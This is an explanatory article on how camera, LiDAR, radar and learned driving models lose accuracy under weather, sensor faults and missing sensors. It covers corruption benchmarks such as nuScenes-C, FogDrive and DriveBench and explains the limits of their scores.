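# How learned perception and driving systems fail under degraded sensing and distribution shift

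## What does a learned driving system sense, and what goes wrong with its input?

An automated vehicle measures its surroundings with cameras, laser scanners and radar. Neural networks turn those measurements into a list of nearby objects, a forecast of how the objects will move or, in some newer designs, a steering command. The networks learn to do this from large collections of recorded driving rather than from hand-written rules, and they can be very accurate on roads and in weather like those in the recordings. Their accuracy may drop when the input changes, for example when mud covers a lens, fog sets in, a cable comes loose, or the vehicle meets something that was rare or absent in the recordings.

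Degraded sensing means any loss of quality, coverage or timeliness in the data from a vehicle's sensors, whether from weather, dirt, damage or a fault. Distribution shift means a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A cracked lens degrades sensing for any model that uses the camera, but whether its images are a distribution shift depends on the model's training data. Brittleness is a large or abrupt loss of performance after a small or ordinary change in the input. Deliberate attacks, such as stickers designed to fool a detector, are a different problem because an adversary searches for the input that does the most harm.

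### What the three sensors measure

A camera collects whatever light reaches it. Its images show colour, texture and lettering, so a network can use them to tell a cyclist from a pedestrian or read a sign. They do not measure distance directly, and software has to estimate it from geometry.

LiDAR measures distance by firing laser pulses and timing their echoes. The distance is half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light. Many thousands of pulses per sweep build up a cloud of 3D points.

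Like LiDAR, radar times echoes, but it uses radio waves about 4 mm long. It uses the change in range between successive waves to measure how fast an object approaches or recedes, which most LiDARs cannot measure directly. Radar can also detect vehicles hidden behind others. However, it resolves angles poorly. *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (Srivastav and Mandal, 2023) gives a resolution of about 1° for a newer automotive radar, against 0.1° horizontally for a spinning LiDAR. At 100 m, one degree spans about 1.7 m, roughly the width of a car, so a radar may detect an object without resolving its shape. Walls and other smooth surfaces also act as mirrors at this wavelength, and echoes that bounce off them on the way back to the radar show up as objects that do not exist.

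### From one frame to a steering command

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the modular stack as the dominant design of the past two decades. A modular stack passes sensor data through separate components in order. Suppose a van has stopped 50 m ahead on a city street. The sensors deliver an image, a point cloud and a set of radar echoes. A localization component compares these with a stored map to work out the vehicle's own position. Perception draws a box around the van, labels it and estimates its speed as zero. Prediction forecasts that the van will stay put for the next few seconds. Planning computes a path around it or a stop behind it, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

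At some point in this chain, the system must combine data from its sensors, a step called sensor fusion. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and another component, often a learned one, merges the boxes they output. In early fusion, a single network detects objects from several sensors' data jointly. Srivastav and Mandal point out that in bad weather, a late-fusion component that has learned to rely on LiDAR for shape may keep doing so even when the radar's estimate has become better, because it doesn't receive the raw data that would reveal the change.

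An end-to-end model takes in camera images, the vehicle's own motion, the desired route and, in some designs, radar or LiDAR data, and outputs steering and acceleration or a planned path, with no hand-specified interfaces in between. Engineers train the whole network jointly, first to imitate human drivers. In the scheme Nebot and Berrio Perez describe, they then train it by reinforcement learning on rare and dangerous situations, many of them synthetic. A 2016 NVIDIA system steered from camera images in fairly simple traffic. Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with one network.

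If a modular system misses a van in fog, an engineer can check its list of detected objects and see that the van is missing. An end-to-end model may offer no comparable list, although some designs keep recognisable perception and planning parts inside the jointly trained network. Nebot and Berrio Perez consider modular designs more brittle because nobody can write a rule for every street scene. They argue that models trained on fleet data cope better with novelty because they have learned from many more unusual situations. This is plausible for traffic situations but applies less clearly to sensor faults, since a fleet of well-maintained cars records plenty of odd junctions but probably very few failing image sensors.

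### Who supervises, and how researchers keep score

The consequences of losing sensor input depend on who is responsible for the drive. In driver assistance, a human must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment, even if the system steers, brakes and changes lanes for the entire trip. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system. The industry labels it "L2++", an extension of Level 2 on the usual 0-to-5 scale of automation. In driverless operation, or Level 4, nobody in the vehicle has to supervise, so the vehicle itself must deal with a blinded camera. Waymo's Level 4 robotaxis use cameras, LiDAR and radar. Tesla's robotaxi pilot, which began in Austin in June 2025 with a safety employee in the passenger seat, uses only cameras.

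A Level 4 service works only within its operational design domain, which covers the roads, weather, light and speeds its developers designed it for. Waymo, for example, opened in Austin within a mapped area and expanded that area as it collected operating data. A change in weather can put a vehicle outside its design domain mid-trip, even on a permitted street.

Most of the evidence about degraded input comes from object detection, where the standard score is mean average precision (mAP). A detector outputs boxes, each with a confidence value. A box counts as correct if it matches a labelled object closely enough, for instance if the area shared by the two boxes is at least half of the area they cover together (researchers write this as mAP@0.5). Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects that it finds. Lowering the confidence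 cut-off finds more objects but usually adds false detections. Average precision is the area under the resulting curve of precision against recall for one class of object, and mAP is the mean over classes. It runs from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 as a percentage. Benchmarks use different matching rules, so their scores are not directly comparable. Standard mAP also gives a missed car at 90 m the same weight as one at 10 m, although the nearer car leaves much less distance to brake.

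Detection scores normally come from open-loop tests, in which the model processes a recording and its output does not affect the next input. If the model steers toward the van, the next frame still shows the view from the original, safely driven car. In a closed-loop test, in a simulator or on a road, the output moves the vehicle and so changes the next input. Small errors can then build up, or the system can correct them.

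### Kinds of fault

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) classifies faults in outward-facing sensors by origin, using the same categories for cameras, LiDAR and radar. Hardware faults are damage and ageing inside the sensor, while environmental faults come from outside it. Calibration faults are errors in the parameters that relate a measurement to a position in the world. Software faults arise in the sensor's firmware, before any perception network receives the data. A fifth category, synergistic faults, covers combinations, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture.

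An engineer usually meets a symptom first, and most symptoms have more than one possible origin.

| Symptom | Possible origins | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Weather effects | Environmental | Fog lowers contrast and LiDAR range; snow adds false points |
| Lens or window contamination | Environmental | Mud, insects, condensation |
| Noise | Hardware, environmental, software | Ageing photodetector; pulses from another car's LiDAR; incomplete noise reduction in a camera |
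| Blockage | Environmental, hardware | Ice on the window; a worn scanner that loses part of its field of view |
| Misalignment | Calibration, environmental | A mount that has shifted; vibration that tilts the sensor while driving |
| Timing errors | Software, hardware | Late frames, wrong timestamps, dropped frames |
| Total loss | Hardware, environmental, software | Electrical overload; water in the housing; a crashed driver program |

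The origin of an input problem determines which safety standard applies. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, including most hardware, calibration and software faults. ISO 21448, the standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers systems that work as built but still perform inadequately, such as a camera in fog. Possenti and colleagues use "fault" for both kinds of problem.

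Some of the worst faults leave the data looking healthy. In the software that accompanies the taxonomy, a silent camera failure repeats the last good image, which stays sharp while the scene changes. A timing fault delivers images up to eight frames late, or 0.8 seconds at ten frames per second. A car at 50 km/h travels 11 m in that time. A misaligned sensor can also produce clean data that are placed in the wrong position. Fusion often relies on the assumption that sensors fail independently and otherwise agree, and Possenti and colleagues expect software, calibration and synergistic faults to violate this assumption.

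Their software has 94 routines for adding such damage to recorded data, with four strengths for each fault that can be graded. Most of the strengths are rules of thumb that nobody has yet calibrated against damaged sensors, and Possenti and colleagues constructed the synergistic entries by combining single faults. The taxonomy therefore describes what can go wrong but gives little information about how often it does. Benchmarks measure how much such synthetic damage, or corruption, reduces accuracy.

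### Why fog, rain, glare and darkness affect the sensors differently

Fog droplets are roughly 1 to 40 micrometres across. They strongly scatter visible light and LiDAR pulses, whose wavelengths of about 0.4 to 1.6 micrometres are comparable to the droplets' size or smaller. Radar's 4 mm wavelength is a hundred times the diameter of the largest droplets, so radar passes through fog with almost no loss.

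For light, the loss follows an exponential law:

P(d) = P(0) · exp(−αd)

Here P(0) is the emitted power, P(d) is the power left after a distance d through the fog, and α is the extinction coefficient, which increases with fog density. With α = 0.02 per metre, 37% of the power is left after 50 m and 14% after 100 m.

For a camera, those figures apply directly, since light from the van crosses the fog once. At 50 m, 37% of the van's own light reaches the lens and scattered daylight replaces the rest, so the van fades toward a uniform grey. A LiDAR pulse crosses the fog twice, so *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026), a simulated driving dataset with three fog densities, uses exp(−2αR) for an object at range R. The van then returns 14% of the power it would return in clear air at 50 m, and 1.8% at 100 m.

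These are shares of power, not of LiDAR points. The sensor records a point as long as its echo stands out from the background, so it may still detect a reflective number plate when it can no longer detect a dark bumper. Fog also reflects light back to the sensor. Where that backscatter is stronger than the echo from the real object, the FogDrive simulation replaces the object's point with a nearer one, which creates a false obstacle in the point cloud.

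Visibility figures can't be compared directly unless they use the same contrast threshold. Panwar and colleagues define visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 5% of its clear-air value, so fog with α = 0.02 has a visibility of about 150 m. Possenti and colleagues use a 2% threshold, which gives the same fog a visibility of 196 m.

Simple formulas can greatly underestimate LiDAR range in fog. *Perception Simplex* (2022), on collision avoidance when obstacle detection fails, multiplies the maximum range by the ratio of the clear-air attenuation coefficient to the current one. In dense fog this reduces range a hundredfold, so a 120 m LiDAR would reach little more than a metre. The FogDrive simulation of a 120 m LiDAR still yields points out to about 36 m when visibility is 50 m. The formula treats absorption and scattering as the only limits on range, but in clear air the spreading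 of the echo and the weak reflectivity of many objects limit it far more.

Rain affects sensors differently from fog because raindrops are much larger, typically millimetres across, and there are far fewer of them per cubic metre. In Srivastav and Mandal's calculations for moderate and heavy rain over 200 m, LiDAR loses much less signal than in fog, and radar loses more than LiDAR, though neither loses much. False points from the drops are a larger problem, because a detector can mistake them for objects. Drops on a camera lens distort and block the view. The signal-loss calculations cover only the air between sensor and object, but water or dirt on a radar's cover also weakens its signal.

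A LiDAR's wavelength also affects its range in bad weather. Water absorbs light at 1550 nm over 100 times more strongly than light at the more common 905 nm, and the survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) cites a comparison in which the 905 nm sensor reached twice as far in heavy rain. Lasers at 1550 nm had once looked like a remedy for fog because they are allowed to emit more power.

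Darkness and glare mainly affect cameras. At night a camera depends on headlamps and street lighting, while LiDAR and radar emit their own signals and work as well as they do in daylight. A low sun can saturate a camera's pixels, which erases the detail in that part of the image. Sunlight also contains the wavelengths LiDAR uses, so direct sun can add background light that makes echoes harder to detect. Sunlight has no practical effect on radar.

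### Fog as both degraded sensing and distribution shift

Degraded sensing and distribution shift can each occur without the other. Srivastav and Mandal mention a chair flying through the air and a loose tyre rolling along the road. Every sensor may measure these objects perfectly, but a detector may still miss them because its training data contained few or no examples. Conversely, if a model is trained on months of footage from one scratched camera and then runs on that camera, there is no distribution shift, but the scratch still hides part of the scene.

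Fog usually brings both, and the FogDrive experiments let us roughly separate the two. Panwar and colleagues trained YOLOv8, a widely used image detector, on clear simulated scenes and tested it on separate scenes, each in a clear version and at three fog densities. They then trained a separate detector on each fog density. The scores are mAP@0.5.

| Test images | Trained on clear images | Trained on the same fog |
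|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.692 | – |
| Light fog (visibility 165 m) | 0.561 | 0.693 |
| Moderate fog (100 m) | 0.459 | 0.716 |
| Dense fog (50 m) | 0.272 | 0.647 |

In dense fog, the score of the detector trained on clear images drops by 0.420. Training on dense fog recovers 0.375 of that, or about nine tenths, on equally foggy test images. Most of the loss therefore came from distribution shift. The pixels still contained evidence of the vehicles, but in a form the first detector had not learned to use. The remaining tenth is closer to pure degraded sensing, since vehicles between 50 and 100 m away have largely disappeared from the image. The detector trained on clear images is brittle even in light fog, where it loses 19% of its score although every labelled vehicle is within 100 m, well inside the visibility limit.

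The split is only approximate. In moderate fog, the fog-trained detector beats the clear-weather reference, apparently because fog also obscures distracting background, so the two effects do not simply add up. The fog is also simulated, and each detector was trained on exactly the fog density it was tested on, an advantage it would not have in real weather.

The LiDAR results from the same dataset are quite different, with training on dense fog hardly improving detection there. A LiDAR-only detector trained on light fog scored 0.913 in light fog and 0.755 in dense fog, while one trained on dense fog scored 0.764 in dense fog. Panwar and colleagues had no clear-weather training run in this experiment, and they used the test scenes to pick the best version of each model, so a gap of 0.009 means little. Still, they give a physical reason for the result. In dense fog, almost no echoes return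 from beyond 36 m, and training cannot supply the missing points.

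## How much accuracy is lost when recorded sensor data are corrupted?

FogDrive covers one kind of weather in simulation. Most other measurements of this type use recordings of real streets and corrupt them by computer, so researchers can test dozens of kinds of corruption on the same scenes.

### The method

A researcher first records a trained model's score on a clean, labelled test set. A program then makes a damaged copy of the test set for each type of corruption at each severity level, usually numbered from 1 to 5. The original labels still apply, because adding synthetic snow to an image does not move the objects in it. The researcher runs the model on every copy without retraining it and compares the results with the clean score. Fifteen corruptions at five levels give 75 scores, which most benchmarks average into one.

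Corrupting recorded data changes the sensor input while keeping everything else fixed, which is very hard to do on the road. Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, point out that datasets recorded in bad weather usually come from different cities, vehicles and sensors than the large training datasets. If a detector does badly on them, the cause could be the weather or any of these other differences.

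The protocol comes from image classification, where a network only has to name the main object in a photograph. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 corruptions to the test photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection, and called the result ImageNet-C. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to estimate how well a model performs on corruptions absent from its training data.

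Between AlexNet (2012) and ResNet-50 (2015), the error rate on clean photographs fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, and errors on corrupted photographs fell to about 77% of AlexNet's. But the amount by which corruption raised a network's error rate hardly improved. The newer networks did better on corrupted photographs mostly because they did better on all photographs.

### From photographs to street scenes

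Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, tested object detectors on the same 15 corruptions. One detector, Faster R-CNN, lost far more accuracy on street scenes than on everyday photographs.

| Test images | Clean score | Mean score under corruption | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC (simple everyday photographs) | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% |
| COCO (everyday photographs) | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
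| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |

The PASCAL scores are higher partly because that dataset has a looser matching rule, so only the last column can be compared between rows, and only roughly. Michaelis and colleagues note that Cityscapes contains many small objects. This would explain much of its larger loss, since a blur a few pixels wide can erase a distant pedestrian but barely affects a horse that fills the frame.

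Detectors newer than Faster R-CNN, which dates from 2015, still lose a lot of accuracy. In the 2026 FogDrive test, YOLOv8 trained on clear images kept 39% of its score in dense fog. That figure is for one severe condition, not an average over many.

### Absolute and relative scores

There are two common ways to condense such results. The absolute score is the mean accuracy under corruption:

P_cor = (1/N) · Σ P(c, s)

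Here P(c, s) is the model's score under corruption c at severity s, and the sum runs over all N combinations. The relative score is the share of clean accuracy that the model keeps:

R = P_cor / P_clean

Dong and colleagues report the relative loss, which is 1 − R.

Accuracy on corrupted data and the share of clean-data accuracy retained can rank detectors in opposite orders. Suppose detector A falls from 60 to 42 mAP and detector B from 50 to 40. A retains 70% of its accuracy and B retains 80%, but A is still 2 points more accurate on the corrupted data. If a fraction p of all driving involves this corruption, A averages 60 − 18p and B averages 50 − 10p. A's lead is 10 − 8p, which is positive however common the corruption is, so on these figures alone A is the better choice.

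The averages may conceal a reason to pick B, though. Here are made-up scores by severity level that produce exactly the same means:

| Severity level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 58 | 55 | 48 | 32 | 17 | 42 |
| Model B | 45 | 43 | 41 | 38 | 33 | 40 |

A is more accurate than B up to level 3, but its accuracy then drops sharply. B is probably the better choice for a vehicle that has to keep driving, or at least stop safely, in the worst conditions. Neither summary score shows this drop, so the results for each level are worth checking when a benchmark publishes them.

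Relative scores also make models with higher clean scores look more robust, even when they lose about as many points as other models. On COCO, Michaelis and colleagues compared nine detectors with clean scores from 35.6 to 50.6, and corruption lowered each score by 17.6 to 20.5 points. The weakest detector lost 17.8 points and the strongest lost 17.9, but their relative scores were 50% and 65%.

### Cameras and LiDAR together

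Driving systems need 3D bounding boxes around objects, and many use LiDAR, so Dong and colleagues designed 27 corruptions for 3D detectors. Four imitate weather, ten imitate sensor faults or interference, and three imitate the effects of motion. Eight change individual objects, for example by removing some of their LiDAR points, and two misalign the LiDAR and camera data in space or time. They applied the corruptions at five severity levels to the public driving datasets KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo to make KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C, and tested 24 detectors.

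The table gives mAP on nuScenes-C, averaged over the five levels, for a camera-only detector, a LiDAR-only detector and one that fuses both sensors. A dash means Dong and colleagues did not apply the corruption to that detector.

| Corruption | BEVFormer (cameras) | CenterPoint (LiDAR) | BEVFusion (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 59.3 | 68.5 |
| Snow | 5.7 | 55.9 | 62.8 |
| Fog | 32.8 | 43.8 | 54.1 |
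| Strong sunlight | 41.7 | 54.2 | 64.4 |
| Gaussian noise in the images | 15.0 | – | 64.4 |
| Fast-moving objects | 20.2 | 44.3 | 51.6 |
| Errors in motion compensation | – | 11.0 | 27.6 |
| Reduced LiDAR field of view | – | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| Delayed data from one sensor | – | – | 49.0 |
| Mean over all corruptions applied | 22.8 | 49.8 | 61.0 |

On average, BEVFormer loses 45% of its accuracy, CenterPoint 16% and BEVFusion 11%. Dong and colleagues conclude that camera-only detectors are the most fragile and that LiDAR may be indispensable. They also warn that averages for different kinds of detector are not directly comparable, because each covers a different set of corruptions. Several of the LiDAR corruptions are very mild; thinning the point cloud, for instance, lowers BEVFusion's accuracy by less than one point.

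Snow corrupts the input to all three detectors, and the camera-only detector loses 86% of its accuracy, compared with 6% for LiDAR. But one program draws snow on the images and another simulates it in the point cloud, so level 3 snow may not be equally heavy in both. The gap may be due as much to very heavy snow in the images as to any weakness of cameras.

Errors in motion compensation cause the largest loss in the table, measured in mAP points. The nuScenes LiDAR completes 20 sweeps per second, so a car at 50 km/h moves about 0.7 m during each sweep. Software corrects the points for this movement using the vehicle's estimate of its own motion. When Dong and colleagues added small random errors to that estimate, CenterPoint lost 81% of its accuracy. As with a misaligned sensor, the system puts correct measurements in the wrong positions. The fault is in localization, so inspecting only the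 LiDAR would not reveal it.

Dong and colleagues trained PointPillars, a LiDAR-only detector, on the clean KITTI and nuScenes datasets and tested each version on the matching corrupted benchmark. With synthetic snow, the detector lost 53% of its accuracy on KITTI-C but only 0.4% on nuScenes-C. The researchers suggest that nuScenes detectors had learned to handle bad weather because the nuScenes training data include rain. This is plausible, but the benchmarks also score detections differently. KITTI requires a car's predicted box to overlap the labelled one by 70%, while nuScenes uses only the distance between their centres on the ground. A box that snow has made slightly too short could therefore fail on KITTI but still pass on nuScenes.

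Results for misaligned sensors vary similarly. Calibration errors between camera and LiDAR reduced the accuracy of EPNet, a fusion detector, by 58% on KITTI-C but had almost no effect on BEVFusion on nuScenes-C. Here the detectors differ as well as the datasets, so it's hard to tell what caused the gap. A statement such as "snow reduces LiDAR detection by half" therefore means little without the dataset, the detector and the matching rule.

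Fusing camera and LiDAR data helps most when only one sensor's data are corrupted. Noise in the images lowers BEVFusion's score by 4 points, since it still has a clean point cloud. When snow degrades both inputs on KITTI-C, the two fusion detectors score about 35, below five of the six LiDAR-only detectors.

### Later benchmarks

Other groups built similar tests for particular kinds of detector. *RoboBEV* (2023) applies eight corruptions to camera-only models that build a top-down map of the surroundings, and *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) extends it to sensor failures in systems with several kinds of sensor. Robo3D tests LiDAR-only models, and *MultiCorrupt* (2024) applies corruptions at several severity levels to detectors that fuse LiDAR and cameras. RoboBEV's dataset is also called nuScenes-C, so a score "on nuScenes-C"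 can come from either of two tests. The older benchmarks remain in use. For example, *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) evaluates its detector on the 27 corruptions from 2023.

*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) corrupts short videos. It uses ten clips of about 4.3 seconds each, recorded from behind a windscreen in Michigan over two days in April 2026. Applying twelve camera corruptions at five levels produces 600 damaged clips, each aligned pixel for pixel with its clean original. The clips have no labelled boxes, so researchers cannot yet use them to measure how much detection accuracy is lost. They could compare a detector's output on the clean and damaged versions of a clip, but that would only measure how consistent the output is, without showing whether it is correct.

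Each DRIVE-C clip comes with a "sensor health" value between 0 and 1. Aher computes it from the severity setting and a weight for each type of corruption, so it necessarily falls as severity rises. That fall therefore doesn't confirm that the index works, although Aher presents it as confirmation. A network trained to estimate the value from the video did poorly, with a correlation of 0.34 over all clips. Its estimates tracked the value well for underexposure (0.77) but not for sensor noise (−0.16).

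### Driving models that answer in language

Some developers want vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in text, to explain or even choose a vehicle's actions. One hope is that these models will handle unfamiliar input better because they have learned from enormous amounts of general data. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* with a benchmark called DriveBench. They asked 12 models questions about 200 moments of driving, using clean images, images corrupted in 15 different ways, and completely black images. A language model graded the replies from 0 to 100.

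Corrupting the images seemed to lower model scores very little. GPT-4o, for instance, scored 75.8 on planning questions with clean images, 75.4 with corrupted images and 73.2 with black images. On multiple-choice questions about how nearby objects were moving, its accuracy was 59.0% with clean images and 59.5% with no images. Humans answered 93.3% of those questions correctly with clean images, and their accuracy dropped considerably when the images were corrupted.

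A model can do this because the questions name the camera and the object's position in the picture, from which it can often guess how a vehicle is moving. Random guessing among three options would score 33%, so GPT-4o's 59.5% must come from the wording or from some answers being more common than others. Open questions are even easier, because a generic answer such as "keep a safe distance" is seldom wrong. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) notes that about 78.6% of the underlying question set's answers about the car's own behaviour were "going straight", so a model could score well on those questions without using the images. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers for DriveBench, but the hints in the wording remained.

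When the images went black, the larger Qwen2-VL model's accuracy on the same movement questions dropped from 60.0% to 23.5%, and Phi-3's dropped from 54.5% to 17.5%. These are the models that clearly relied on the images, even though they would look worst in an ordinary robustness table. A small loss can also mean that accuracy was already near chance with clean images. On four-option questions about the car's own behaviour, GPT-4o scored 25.5% with clean images, about what guessing would achieve.

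Xie and colleagues also mentioned the damage in the question, for example by asking about important objects "in the snowy day". GPT-4o's accuracy then fell for 14 of the 15 corruptions, by up to 14 points, and models more often replied that they could not tell from such an image. Xie and colleagues take this as evidence that models can recognise damaged input but rarely mention it unprompted. But mentioning a crashed camera in the question hints at the expected reply. For a driving system, "I cannot tell" may well be the better answer, even if it lowers the score.

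The models in that study date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may use images better. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition with a track built on DriveBench. The baseline, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 43.5 overall and the winning team scored 61.0. The winner's gains came mainly from open questions, which a language model graded. On multiple-choice perception questions in the final phase, the winner scored 53.1%, well below the baseline's 78.6%. Another prize-winning team included the dataset's records of nearby objects, with their types and coordinates, in its prompts. A dirty lens does not affect those records, so a high score obtained with them is weak evidence that a model can interpret images taken through a dirty lens.

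### How far to trust the numbers

Severity levels are mostly the benchmark designer's choice. Aher sets the five levels of DRIVE-C at 0.08, 0.18, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no link to visibility in metres or rainfall in millimetres. *RESBev* (2026), which follows the RoboBEV protocol with ten corruptions at three levels, says its levels are set to avoid "excessive performance drops". These choices partly determine both a benchmark's average accuracy loss and its ranking of corruptions. Motion errors cause the largest loss on nuScenes-C, for example, but they would have ranked lower if the errors in the vehicle's estimated motion had been smaller. Comparisons between two models on identical data are much less affected.

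Corruption severity levels would be easier to interpret in physical units. Foggy Cityscapes, a synthetic dataset that Michaelis and colleagues used as a check, defines its three fog levels by extinction coefficients of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre. With a 5% contrast threshold, these correspond to visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 m, which an engineer can compare with a weather report.

The averaging is also arbitrary. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as expected accuracy when each corruption occurs as often as it does in the real world. Their benchmark and its successors give every corruption and severity level equal weight, so a rare fault at level 5 counts as much as light rain. This is presumably because nobody knows the real frequencies.

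Synthetic weather is simpler than real weather. The "strong sunlight" on nuScenes-C left BEVFormer's score unchanged, whereas a real low sun can wipe out part of an image. Real conditions also occur together, such as snow, darkness and a dirty lens, while the standard tests apply one corruption at a time. Even so, Dong and colleagues say that their detectors behaved consistently on synthetic and real bad weather, and Michaelis and colleagues found that improvements on synthetic corruptions went along with improvements in real rain and snow. Both findings support using the benchmarks to compare models, but give less reason to trust the exact percentage of accuracy lost. Real fog data are available in DENSE, which *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) describes as having about 12,000 samples from more than 10,000 km of driving in northern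 Europe and another 1,500 from a fog chamber.

Most of these benchmarks score each frame separately, so they don't show how errors are spread over time. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 20% of frames. If the misses are scattered, the tracking software can fill the gaps from neighbouring frames. If they come in one unbroken run of two seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 28 m without detecting the pedestrian. Mud on a lens produces unbroken runs of misses because it stays in place, whereas a program that draws a new random patch for each frame tends to produce scattered ones. DRIVE-C's continuous clips are a step towards testing this, but they are very short and allow only open-loop tests.

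The rule against training on the test corruptions is hard to enforce. Michaelis and colleagues repeated it and supplied four separate corruptions for tuning, but one of the winning teams in the RoboSense Challenge trained on all 15 of DriveBench's corruption types. The team's overall score therefore measures performance on types of corruption its model had already seen. The training did not help the model identify the corruptions, and it scored 51.9% on those questions, against 81.7% for the baseline. The same problem arises unintentionally with large vision-language models, which are trained on huge numbers of web images. Many of those images are blurred, noisy or heavily compressed, so few standard camera corruptions are likely to be new to these models.

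## What happens when a sensor is missing, and can the others make up for it?

Under most standard corruptions, every sensor still delivers some signal. But a severed cable or a crashed sensor driver removes the signal, and a thick patch of mud removes part of it. A network can also lose coverage when it is moved to a vehicle with sensors in different places. Another sensor often still covers the missing part of the scene, so how much performance drops depends largely on whether the network can work from that sensor alone.

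### Removing a whole sensor

*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) introduced nuScenes-R and Waymo-R, two benchmarks that imitate sensor failures by deleting or altering recorded data. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on nuScenes-R, including the paper's own, MoME. All the detectors below fuse a LiDAR with six cameras, and the scores are mean average precision (mAP).

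| Detector | All working | No LiDAR | No cameras | LiDAR limited to the front 120° | Mud on the cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 0.0 | 61.6 | 20.3 | 65.5 |
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 0.2 | 58.8 | 22.0 | 64.8 |
| SparseFusion | 71.0 | 0.0 | 59.7 | 24.0 | 67.2 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 38.3 | 61.7 | 43.9 | 65.0 |
| MoME | 71.2 | 42.5 | 63.6 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

BEVFusion loses 14% of its accuracy without cameras and nearly all of it without LiDAR. The six camera images still show the surrounding vehicles when the LiDAR is missing, and the camera-only BEVFormer scored 41.7 on clean nuScenes images in tests by Dong and colleagues. CMT and MoME score about the same without LiDAR, so roughly 30 of MoME's 71 points depend on information that only the LiDAR supplies. BEVFusion, TransFusion and SparseFusion lose those 30 points and about 40 more because they cannot use even good images without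 LiDAR.

*TransFusion* (2022) describes a detector that produces its initial boxes from the point cloud alone and then refines them using images, so without a point cloud it has no boxes to refine.

BEVFusion avoids this bottleneck by converting both sensors' data into top-down feature maps and merging them, so its dependence on LiDAR must come from training. LiDAR measures position directly, and accurate positions raise the nuScenes score. If every training example includes a point cloud, the later layers never have to locate an object from images alone. An empty LiDAR map is then also a distribution shift, because the network never received one in training.

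A network may rely more on its cameras instead if its task depends more on appearance. Hao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?*, tested networks that draw lane dividers, pedestrian crossings and road boundaries from sensor data. One of them, HIMap, scored 74.3 mAP with both sensors, and a version trained on LiDAR alone scored 64.3. When the cameras crashed, the fused version kept 63% of its accuracy, or about 47 mAP, which was 17 points below the LiDAR-only version even though its LiDAR still worked. The gap may be larger when all cameras fail, because Hao and colleagues describe the crash as complete but average the results over three severity levels, and the milder levels may leave some cameras running.

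### Blocked views and relocated sensors

When the LiDAR in the table covers only the front 120°, a third of the full circle, TransFusion, BEVFusion and SparseFusion keep between 30% and 34% of their accuracy, about what one would expect if they detected nothing outside that wedge. MoME keeps 71%. If it matched its full-sensor score of 71.2 inside the wedge and its no-LiDAR score of 42.5 everywhere else, the weighted average would be about 52, close to the 50.6 that Park and colleagues measured. This is only a rough check, because objects are not spread evenly around a car and mAP does not average neatly over directions. Still, it suggests that MoME uses the cameras about as well as it can where LiDAR is missing.

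Mud on the cameras lowers these detectors' scores by only a few points, since the LiDAR still covers the whole scene. DETR3D, which uses only cameras and so has no LiDAR to compensate, drops from 34.9 to 14.3 under the same mud.

Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Descriptor*, extended such tests to radar with the Occluded nuScenes dataset. It adds dirt, water blur, scratches and a translucent haze to the camera images. Scripts can also switch off one of the five radars, delete a chosen share of radar or LiDAR points, or cut an angular sector out of the point cloud. With blocked input, BEVFusion's detection score fell by 14%. BEVCar's score for mapping the road from cameras and radar fell by 15%, and SimpleBEV's score for marking the area that vehicles occupy fell by 28%. The tasks and metrics differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the networks. Kumar and colleagues also report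 only one blocked score per network, so the results don't separate the effect of a light haze from that of opaque dirt.

Moving a camera changes the geometry that a network may have learned. Suppose a network judges distance from the point where a tyre meets the road. A camera at height h sees a point on flat ground at an angle θ below the horizon, and the distance is

d = h / tan θ

To a camera mounted 2 m up on a van, a tyre 20 m away appears 5.7° below the horizon. A network trained on a car with its camera at 1.5 m would place that tyre at 15 m. In nuScenes scoring, a box counts as a match if its centre is within 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 m of the labelled one, depending on the threshold, so a 5 m error fails at all four. Camera tilt causes larger distance errors at long range. For a camera at 1.5 m, a tyre 50 m away appears 1.7° below the horizon, and an unnoticed tilt of one degree can increase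 the estimate to about 120 m. Networks that receive the camera's calibration as an input can allow for a known new position, but not for a mount that has shifted since the last calibration.

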